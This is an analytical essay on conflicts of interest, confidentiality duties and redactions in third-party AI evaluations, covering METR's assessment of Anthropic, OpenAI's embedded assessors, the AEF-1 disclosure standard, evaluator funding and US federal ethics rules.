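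In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder, and that the mathematicians deserved to know who might see their work. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch kept a separate set OpenAI had not seen. Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed the o3 score, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

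On a generous reading, the confidentiality clause protected a real commercial secret, which was that OpenAI was working on a model good enough at mathematics to need such a test. But the clause also hid who had paid for FrontierMath and who had the answers, which readers need to know to judge a test. For about six weeks, this led people to treat FrontierMath as independent of the companies whose models it would rank.

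Hiding a relationship for a while can be reasonable. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is, and even among themselves they call the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Competitors who learned that an evaluation had started could infer that a release was close. This secrecy does little harm if it ends when the findings are published, because nobody has relied on them before then. Under Epoch's contract, by contrast, people could read about the benchmark, write problems for it and quote it before they could learn of OpenAI's role.

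### Critics who have seen private information

Unlike a non-disparagement promise, a confidentiality duty forbids both praise and criticism based on private information. In principle, it therefore leaves the public less informed without pushing opinion in the company's favour. It also leaves people free to discuss public facts, though this freedom has complications.

Suppose a former employee criticises her old company's published safety report and cites only public documents. While she worked there, she also read internal tests that bear on the same question. If the tests support her criticism, her choice of which claim to criticise may reveal what they showed. If the report makes fifty claims and she disputes only one, readers who know where she used to work will guess that she learned something relevant there. The company may suspect that she found the public evidence because of what she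 knew privately, and she would struggle to prove otherwise.

If the tests contradict her criticism, she is in a worse position. Everything she writes could be true and drawn from public information, and she would still be leading readers to a conclusion she has reason to think is false. She can't correct them without breaching her duty of confidentiality. She could stay silent, but if she comments freely on every other subject, her silence on this one would hint at what the tests found.

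Under METR's confidentiality policy, as the organisation described it in February 2026, staff must base any comment on AI companies solely on public information and include a caveat saying so. They may make specific points, for instance that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, or that one company's model outperformed another's on METR's tests. METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, such as the claim that no company has anything close to a given capability.

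It makes sense to treat specific criticism of a published framework differently from a sweeping claim. Anyone can check whether the framework lacks a component, but a sweeping claim from someone known to have seen unreleased models sounds like news about those models, whatever the speaker based it on. METR also warns staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something gives away information by exclusion, and that their forecasts on public prediction markets could give away information too. Its six levels of confidentiality cover its funding and relationships with companies as well as technical secrets. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

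This rule is better at preventing leaks than misleading comments. A METR researcher could follow it and still publish a criticism that private evidence undermines. Readers can't tell from the caveat that a comment rests on public information whether its author knows more. A better caveat would add that the author has seen relevant non-public information and has not used it. If the author said this every time, whether the private evidence helped or hurt the argument, it would reveal nothing about what that evidence shows. Asking everyone who has seen private information to stay quiet would be more drastic, because it would silence many of the best-informed critics.

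### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A company can waive a confidentiality duty owed to it whenever it likes, so it can release flattering facts and withhold the rest. A right to redact lets it make that choice line by line. The most important recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

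METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

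Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. At the top of the report, METR disclosed that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

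After the redactions, the published evidence was mostly an analysis of benchmark scores. METR's main estimate was that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A reader with only this evidence could reasonably believe that the acceleration was small. METR's confidence in a figure near two therefore rests partly on evidence it can't show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the full case was stronger than the published one. That may be right, but the redacted evidence is probably not conclusive, since METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous.

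An evaluator's right to publish its conclusion limits the damage from selective redaction. Suppose an evaluator finds seven alarming pieces of evidence and three reassuring ones, and the company removes five of the alarming ones. Readers will see two alarming pieces against three reassuring ones and be reassured. If the evaluator can still publish its verdict and say that it rests partly on redacted evidence, the company can weaken the published case for that verdict but can't make the report support the opposite one.

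Anthropic let METR publish some unwelcome findings. In August, the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and included a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have redacted this comparison because it drew on the private report. The company also let METR publish its main criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

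Anthropic could control what METR was able to report by declining individual requests for information, as well as by redacting. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It did so midway through the evaluation, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, but a statement covering only redactions would have left it out, because the evidence was never given to METR and so could not be redacted.

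An evaluator can also tell readers whether it thinks the redactions were fair. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it compared the private and public versions and judged the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026 it recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, so readers can't tell whether METR disagreed or took no view. They have some reason to wonder, because METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

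### Judgement in place of evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their difficult judgement calls. Publishing the evidence would also help readers spot evaluators who go easy on a company. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as she could, even though METR had not published its prompts or code.

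The November assessment was much further from it. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. This strengthens the case for disclosing evaluators' ties, which matter more to readers when the company has removed most of the best evidence.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions appears genuine. Another of Cotra's arguments for publishing evidence is that competitors learn from it, since they can rarely share details privately. That is useful when the evidence is about how to monitor a model, but a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research would help rivals speed up theirs, and many people who worry about AI safety don't want anyone to go faster. However, only the company and the evaluator know how much of the redacted material would help rivals in this way.

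A trusted third party could check the redactions. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

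Byrne's argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic had already shown the material to METR, so it evidently accepts that some outsiders may see it. Confiding in a committee is riskier than confiding in an evaluator, though, because parliamentary privilege protects what MPs say in proceedings and a contract can't easily bind them. Anthropic did not make that point in its letter. A government body with a legal duty of confidence, such as the AI Security Institute, might be a better choice. Mowshowitz endorsed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

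### OpenAI's dismissals and its terms for assessors

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot by talking to its staff, who have their own confidentiality duties. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute about what they had shared. By 2 October there were reports that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

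On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers gave a very different account, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports alongside the company's. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before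 sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still say more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't tell which parts are true. Whoever was right, an employee who can't work out what Korbak did wrong has a good reason to tell the next evaluator less. The three researchers feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

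On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors. Apollo Research's terms show most clearly who controls publication. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports that include a list of the questions it could not assess. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

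The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test on its latest model. Apollo could check the test records, but if they are inconclusive, it needs OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

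This rule is defensible because engineers misremember and speculate, and they may talk more freely if their remarks won't appear in print without confirmation. But it also gives the company control over the evidence it can least predict, and it comes soon after a dispute over what the company's staff told an evaluator. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a real protection because each refusal will look bad for the company. It works only if Apollo describes the subject of the refused attestation precisely enough for readers to see why it matters, and that description may itself be confidential.

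The other agreements differ. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR would set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but a company that tells the public it has four independent assessors should make clear that one of them reports mainly to the company.

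Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and that others criticised the limits on access. He gave OpenAI credit for acting without being forced to, even though what it did fell short of Altman's promise. The redaction terms are better than the complaints might suggest, because they ban the removal of findings for being unfavourable. Evaluators should want that safeguard in every contract. It will be hard to apply, since an embarrassing fact about an unreleased model is usually confidential too.

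### What an evaluator can publish about a confidentiality duty

An evaluator can describe a confidentiality duty in some detail without revealing the information it protects. The names of the parties are the easiest detail to publish. OpenAI named all four of its assessors at the start of their work. If naming a company early would expose an unreleased model, the evaluator can wait, but it should name the company by the time it publishes its findings.

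An evaluator can also publish the scope of the duty by describing the categories of confidential information without revealing the contents. METR did this in its table for algorithmic progress and bottlenecks. A few items were hard to describe without giving them away, but METR could still cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant point in the text. A former employee can describe the duty in a single sentence, such as "I may not reveal non-public information that I learned at OpenAI between 2019 and 2023."

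An evaluator should disclose both its period of access and how long its confidentiality duty lasts. METR's access for the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, but readers can't tell from those dates how long its staff must keep quiet about what they saw. The length of the duty matters because outsiders can eventually check the work if the duty expires after two years, but may never be able to if it is permanent.

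An evaluator can also publish the company's redaction rights, including any veto, and whether the company used them. The statement can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated in one sentence that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions. This statement is more useful than a count of redactions, since a company might remove forty trivial details or one decisive number. The evaluator should also list any evidence the company refused to provide or withdrew, as METR did with the check on computing power.

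Someone whose contract has a secrecy clause covering their ties to an AI company cannot disclose those ties unless the company releases them from the clause or a law overrides it. An evaluator can avoid this by refusing to sign without the right to publish its ties. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, while the company still wants the evaluator's name on the report. Besiroglu concluded only after the agreement with OpenAI was made that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its mathematicians.

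## What AI evaluators now disclose

AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations, is the closest thing to a common rule on which ties evaluators should publish. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025 and describes Transluce as the founder and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued it. Some of the organisations that follow AEF-1 also helped to develop it, including SecureBio. The forum lists METR and Transluce as early adopters.

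### What AEF-1 forbids and what evaluators only have to declare

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Under section 2.2, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". If OpenAI controlled a testing firm, the firm could not meet AEF-1 when it evaluated an OpenAI model, even if it fully disclosed the relationship.

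The standard is less strict about payment. SecureBio says in its account of how it fulfils AEF-1 that it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses in every public report whether it received funding, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Allowing disclosed fees but not fees tied to a particular finding is the right rule, although an evaluator who wants another contract next year has a reason to please the client even when the fee is fixed.

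According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. Readers of such a policy learn which rules the organisation follows, but not necessarily which ties its staff have.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and it lists specific items. These include any equity that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. On family finances, Bak-Coleman says the standard covers direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant. Under section 2.4 alone, an evaluator who discloses simultaneous employment can carry on with the work.

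None of the provisions that Bak-Coleman quotes, or that the evaluators describe in their own policies, mentions a surviving non-disparagement or confidentiality promise. The general duty in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover one, because on almost any reading, someone who has promised never to criticise OpenAI has a potential conflict when evaluating it. But the evaluator has to think of the promise without a prompt, and a voluntary standard does not override a secrecy clause. Beth Barnes of METR, for example, was under a promise of this kind until OpenAI released her in 2024.

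A hypothetical researcher left OpenAI in early 2024, signed its exit agreement and was never released from it. She has sold her shares, but she consulted for OpenAI until last month and is waiting to hear about a job at Anthropic. Her team is now comparing the two companies' models. She can truthfully answer no to the question about simultaneous employment. Her exit agreement, consulting and job application would be disclosed only under the general duty, and only if she or a colleague recognised each one as a conflict.

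### The embedded-evaluation letter and Anthropic's equity rule

The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 set out stricter terms for evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories worked at METR, SecureBio or Transluce, so they had a professional interest in how companies choose and treat embedded evaluators.

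The AI Evaluator Forum letter is stricter than the AEF-1 standard about who may control an evaluator. It would bar any frontier company from owning or governing an embedded evaluator, whereas Section 2.2 of AEF-1 concerns only the company that provides the system under evaluation. A firm controlled by Google could therefore meet Section 2.2 when evaluating an OpenAI model. The letter also calls on evaluators to mitigate potential conflicts as well as disclose them, but leaves the method to them.

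Another term in the letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and assure them that an unflattering report won't end their funding. This would help an evaluator who used to work at the company and worried that it might use an old exit agreement against them. But the protection would come only from the company where the evaluator is embedded. A former OpenAI employee embedded at Anthropic would have no such assurance from OpenAI if their report compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. The letter also urges companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements, but it doesn't address promises evaluators made to previous employers.

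Companies can impose their own conditions. Anthropic wrote in October that its evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Removing this tie is better than having readers guess how much a shareholding influenced a report. But the condition is narrow, because an evaluator with OpenAI shares could satisfy it while assessing Anthropic.

### How four evaluators handle money

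METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio have all published statements about conflicts of interest, and they disagree most about money. METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It says independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should get fair pay, as people do in established industries. Apollo generally asks clients for the market rate, but it refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

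Apollo's approach has a clear advantage for readers, because a fee under a contract is easy to declare and everyone understands roughly what it means. A donation from someone whose wealth depends on an AI company is harder to interpret. Still, an organisation that relies on a few large clients for its income can't easily afford to lose one. Apollo's norms also predate its January 2026 announcement that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Such a company can sell shares to outside investors, and the published norms restrict investment only from organisations that Apollo evaluates. An investor with a large stake in one of those organisations could presumably still buy shares in Apollo.

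METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts what it calls significant free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges objected that tokens are worth money and are the main thing these companies sell, so an organisation that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them is not financially independent.

The objection is weaker when free access is used for evaluations, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it. Such access is no more suspicious than a car maker lending a car for a road test. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, which reduces its ordinary running costs. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could help readers weigh the benefit by publishing the tokens' approximate value each year and how much went to evaluations. Transluce may also accept computing credits,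 and its policy is to disclose them in the research that uses them.

### Donations from company employees

AI company employees have become important donors to AI safety work. METR cannot accept donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct, while Transluce accepts them and publishes the share of its revenue they provide. In 2025, 6% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had never carried out a paid evaluation.

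Together, employees of these two companies provided 38% of Transluce's revenue. "Unrestricted" means the donors did not tie the money to a particular project. Transluce also refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a line of research off limits. Donors can still stop giving. If Anthropic's value dropped by 10% and its employees' donations fell in proportion, Transluce would lose about 3% of its revenue. It would lose nearly a third if those donors took offence at a report and stopped giving.

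The donations could also lead readers to suspect bias against OpenAI. Transluce is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and employees of a leading rival gave it more than five times as much in 2025 as OpenAI's staff did. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose with its results whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of any of these companies. The percentages make this good rule more useful, because a statement that Transluce "receives donations from employees of AI companies" would be true whether their share was 1% or 90%.

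Transluce counts a donor as a company employee only if the person worked there when they gave the money. The 32% would therefore exclude someone who resigned from Anthropic in March and donated Anthropic shares in April, as well as an outside investor who had never worked there. Either could have as large a financial stake in the company as a current employee.

### Shares, past jobs and old contracts

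Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Transluce recuses, at a minimum, anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant" financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Transluce's policy does not define "significant". It defines "direct equity" but does not use the term in any of its rules.

Transluce's wording could also allow other ties. Its staff and board members must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation, but the minimum recusal rule mentions only people who carry one out. A board member with a large shareholding would have to report it but might still oversee the work, though Transluce may recuse people in other cases or give their work extra scrutiny. The recusal rule also applies only to evaluations of the company the person has an interest in, so an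 employee with Anthropic shares could work on an evaluation of OpenAI.

The table compares the four organisations' public statements. A dash means that the statement has no specific rule on that tie. The organisation may still have one, because METR and SecureBio link to longer conflict policies, and Apollo has shared only some details of its internal policy.

| Tie | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | SecureBio |
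|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | Takes none from AI companies | Generally asks for the market rate | Allowed and disclosed; none so far | Sometimes asks for costs; always disclosed |
| Current equity | — | Recusal for a financial interest | Recusal for a significant interest, including a spouse's or dependant's | — |
| Past employment | — | — | — | — |
| Job talks | — | — | — | — |
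| Donations from company staff | Refuses them | — | Accepts them and publishes the share | — |
| Free computing | Accepts and acknowledges it | — | May accept it; discloses it where used | — |
| Social ties | — | — | — | — |
| Surviving contracts | — | — | — | — |

All four evaluators also have a broader commitment that could fill some of the gaps. METR discloses any conflict it has not mitigated, SecureBio discloses other conflicts relevant to an assessment, Transluce requires staff to report potential conflicts, and Apollo does not accept work that would misrepresent its research. But the specific rules are mostly about money, and none of the statements has a separate rule for past employment or for contracts that still apply after someone leaves a company. Former company staff are common in the field, and OpenAI's exit agreements were public knowledge by mid-2024.

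### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman first posted on the subject in November 2026, writing about the Forum's members and their funders. In response, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published a second post on 3 December, arguing that the standard was full of loopholes. He complained that almost all of its 39 references were about AI, that about a third were self-citations, and that it did not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest.

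Bak-Coleman's most convincing criticism is that the question about simultaneous employment has no look-back period. An evaluator who stopped working or consulting for the company last week can answer no. He contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

His examples are Tom Cunningham, the former OpenAI employee now at METR, and Luke Hewitt, the former OpenAI consultant. Bak-Coleman says that Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI does not appear in the AEF-1 checklist of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Hewitt had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, which describes the model and its safety testing. He later co-wrote the Transluce report on how models behave around mental health, which evaluated GPT-4o.

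Bak-Coleman found the details on the two men's own websites, so neither hid his career, and neither case is evidence that anyone slanted a finding. Hewitt's tie is more relevant because he had helped the company with work on a model that he later assessed. A reader of the mental health report would want to know that, and should not have to look up every author to find out. Both cases are also awkward for the Forum, because its letter links to METR's report and Transluce's mental health evaluation as early uses of AEF-1.

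A 48-month look-back would fix this for jobs and consulting, where loyalties and friendships tend to fade, but it would be the wrong rule for contracts and shares. Someone who left OpenAI in January 2022 would have passed the limit by now, but a promise never to criticise the company would still bind them unless OpenAI had released them. Evaluators should declare such promises and any shares for as long as they have them.

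The same question also does not cover job offers. Bak-Coleman's example is the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic during the November assessment. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate, since job talks are not employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR had apparently volunteered a tie that the checklist did not cover. That is to METR's credit, but it also supports his complaint, since anyone who read only the checklist would not have learned of the talks.

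Job talks may influence an evaluator more than a past job does, because a candidate's future salary may depend on the company's current opinion of them, while a former employee has already been paid. Disclosure after the fact is also less satisfactory for job talks than for other ties, because METR could have moved the evaluator to different work when the talks began. How worried a reader should be depends heavily on whether METR limited the evaluator's role.

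Bak-Coleman's criticism about competitors is weaker. He is right that section 2.2 would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator of Anthropic, or the reverse. But his example is Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, and he acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, so the disagreement is over whether to permit the tie.

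He also objects that AEF-1 is too soft on family, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. No specific item on the checklist would reveal the sister's shares. Limiting disclosure to the household is reasonable for ordinary shareholdings, because most adults do not share their finances with their siblings. But a rule could cover recent gifts from the evaluator without making everybody investigate their relatives. Friends are harder to cover, because few people could list all their friends at AI companies and most would resent having to publish the list.

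### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Bak-Coleman's other main complaint is that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his November post, he described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that help create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

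Gyges had traced one such chain in September. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspected the money was always likely to reach METR, but conceded there was no proof and that METR appeared to have mostly cut the connection.

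This is a weaker tie than a shareholding, because the evaluator may be unaware of the donor's investments and the donor may not know what a particular evaluation will find. METR's funding also comes from many sources, including foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. An evaluator with one dominant donor would have more reason to worry about that donor's investments.

Evaluators could still disclose their largest donors' stakes in AI companies with little effort. METR names many of its supporters but does not list their stakes in AI companies beside their names. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees, but that figure would leave out money from an investor who owned 5% of Anthropic and had never worked there. An evaluator could ask anyone who provides more than, say, a tenth of its revenue about any substantial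 stake in a company it evaluates, and publish the answer.

Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He thought this missed the point because his concern was whether the public could trust the structure as a whole. But these details matter, because an evaluator who has sold their shares no longer gains when the company's value rises, and a critic who treats them like a current shareholder gives them no reason to sell. His argument about appearances is stronger, since outsiders usually can't tell who has sold.

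### A general duty or a list of questions

The best defence of AEF-1 is its general duty to disclose any relevant potential conflict. No checklist can cover every tie, and a longer one might encourage evaluators to stop thinking once they had completed it. METR's longer conflict policy also relies on general judgement. In the passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, staff are to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person with the conflict contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

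This is a good test because it can cover almost any tie, including an old contract, a friendship or a job offer. Its weakness is that METR's own people apply it, and they have to guess how the organisation looks to outsiders. Someone who has spent years in a small field where everybody knows each other may think a friendship with a developer's staff is too ordinary to mention. METR also promises to report only *unmitigated* conflicts, so if it decides that extra review has dealt with a conflict, readers may never be able to judge that decision for themselves.

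METR has sometimes disclosed more than a checklist would have required. It reported the job talks, its staff's social ties to AI company employees, and its use of a shared research centre. These disclosures suggest that a general duty to disclose can work when the people applying it are conscientious. They are poor evidence about other organisations, because readers can't tell from an organisation's reports whether it has left out similar ties.

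AEF-1 already combines a general duty to disclose with specific questions. The Forum could add questions about jobs and consulting in the past four years, current job talks, and promises that limit what an evaluator may say about any frontier company. These would take a few minutes to answer. They would also remove the excuse of having forgotten to mention an old contract under the general duty, because answering "no" to a direct question about it would be a false statement.

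### Who checks the answers

Even with better questions, evaluators would still be reporting on themselves. Transluce relies on its staff to report their own conflicts and decides what to do about them. SecureBio promises to keep a time-stamped changelog of its principles, which readers can use to check whether it has loosened a rule, but not whether it has followed the rule. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. That would be expensive for a non-profit that had about 35 employees, though a review every year or two would cost much less than checking each report.

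The European AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. At a workshop in July 2026, experts from 19 organisations commented on the proposed system and its criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes evaluators who are free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A regulator could demand contracts and shareholding records that an evaluator would never publish, and could penalise false answers. But if the scores cover only influence from the company under evaluation, they will miss an evaluator's shares in a rival or promise not to criticise one.

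Anthropic is also working on a proposal for how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. EconoTimes reports that the proposal's target date is 15 December 2026.

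## What government AI staff must declare

METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic during its November assessment of the company. A US federal official in the same position would probably have committed a crime by continuing to work on the assessment without a waiver, even after disclosing the talks.

Government ethics rules are generally stricter than AEF-1 about shares and future jobs. They are much vaguer about promises from a past job that still apply, and the public sees little of what most officials declare.

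### Shares and job talks

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's criminal title applies to anyone in the executive branch who works "personally and substantially" on a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Such work includes advising and investigating as well as making the decision. Officials must also consider the financial interests of their spouse, their minor children, any organisation that employs them, and anyone with whom they are negotiating about a job. A wilful breach is punishable by up to five years in prison.

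Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), officials must recuse themselves from a particular matter only if it would have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of these interests and no waiver or exemption applies. A particular matter must focus on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them.

Suppose an official at NIST owns $50,000 of OpenAI shares, and her manager asks her to test whether the company's next model can help hackers. A bad result could delay the release and lower the value of her shares, so she would probably have to refuse. She could still help write a general paper on how schools use AI. Under AEF-1, an outside evaluator with the same shares could run the test and disclose the holding, although some evaluators' own policies would bar them from running it.

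Section 208 makes no allowance for shares the owner cannot sell. Beth Barnes of METR had to wait until 2023 to sell her OpenAI equity, and an official in that situation would have had to avoid work affecting the company or get a waiver. Most officials who have to divest can apply to defer the capital gains tax on the sale.

### Past jobs and old contracts

An official who has sold their shares in a former employer usually has no financial interest left, so section 208 no longer applies. The main rule on past jobs is then the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025). For one year after leaving a company, an official should stay out of a matter to which the company is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise them to take part anyway.

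In one of the rule's examples, managers at the Securities and Exchange Commission assign a new employee to investigate insider trading at the brokerage the employee has just left. The agency might keep the employee off the investigation but let them review one of the brokerage's routine filings. The recusal period is two years if the former employer made what the Code of Federal Regulations calls a "covered payment". This is roughly a large payment outside the company's normal pay scheme that it decided to make after learning the person might join the government.

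The impartiality rule covers only matters that involve specific parties, and legislation usually doesn't. An official who left Anthropic three months ago might have to stay out of a test of its latest model but could help draft a bill to regulate every frontier developer, even though the bill could matter far more to Anthropic than the test.

The rule is less clear about a promise never to criticise a former employer. An official has a "covered relationship" with anyone with whom they have "a business, contractual, or other financial relationship", and this part of the definition has no time limit. A non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI is a contract with OpenAI, so on a literal reading the relationship lasts as long as the promise does. But the words "other financial relationship" suggest that the drafters were thinking of contracts that involve money. The rule also ends recusal over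 a former employer after one year. That limit would have very little effect if a confidentiality agreement counted as a continuing relationship, because nearly every employee signs one.

The rule's catch-all provision fits an old promise better. Under it, employees should use the same process if any other circumstance would raise a question about their impartiality. In the rule's example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a jet engine made by a division that a lifelong best friend runs. The employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would question their impartiality. A tester who has promised never to criticise the manufacturer seems at least as compromised as one who is friends with the division's head.

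The agency also has to ignore the employee's reputation for honesty when it decides, which sensibly avoids arguments about character. However, the process normally starts with the employee, who has to recognise the problem and mention it. Most employees don't have to put a recusal in writing, and the agency doesn't have to record an authorisation unless the employee asks. A journalist asking how an agency handled an old OpenAI contract might therefore find that no document exists.

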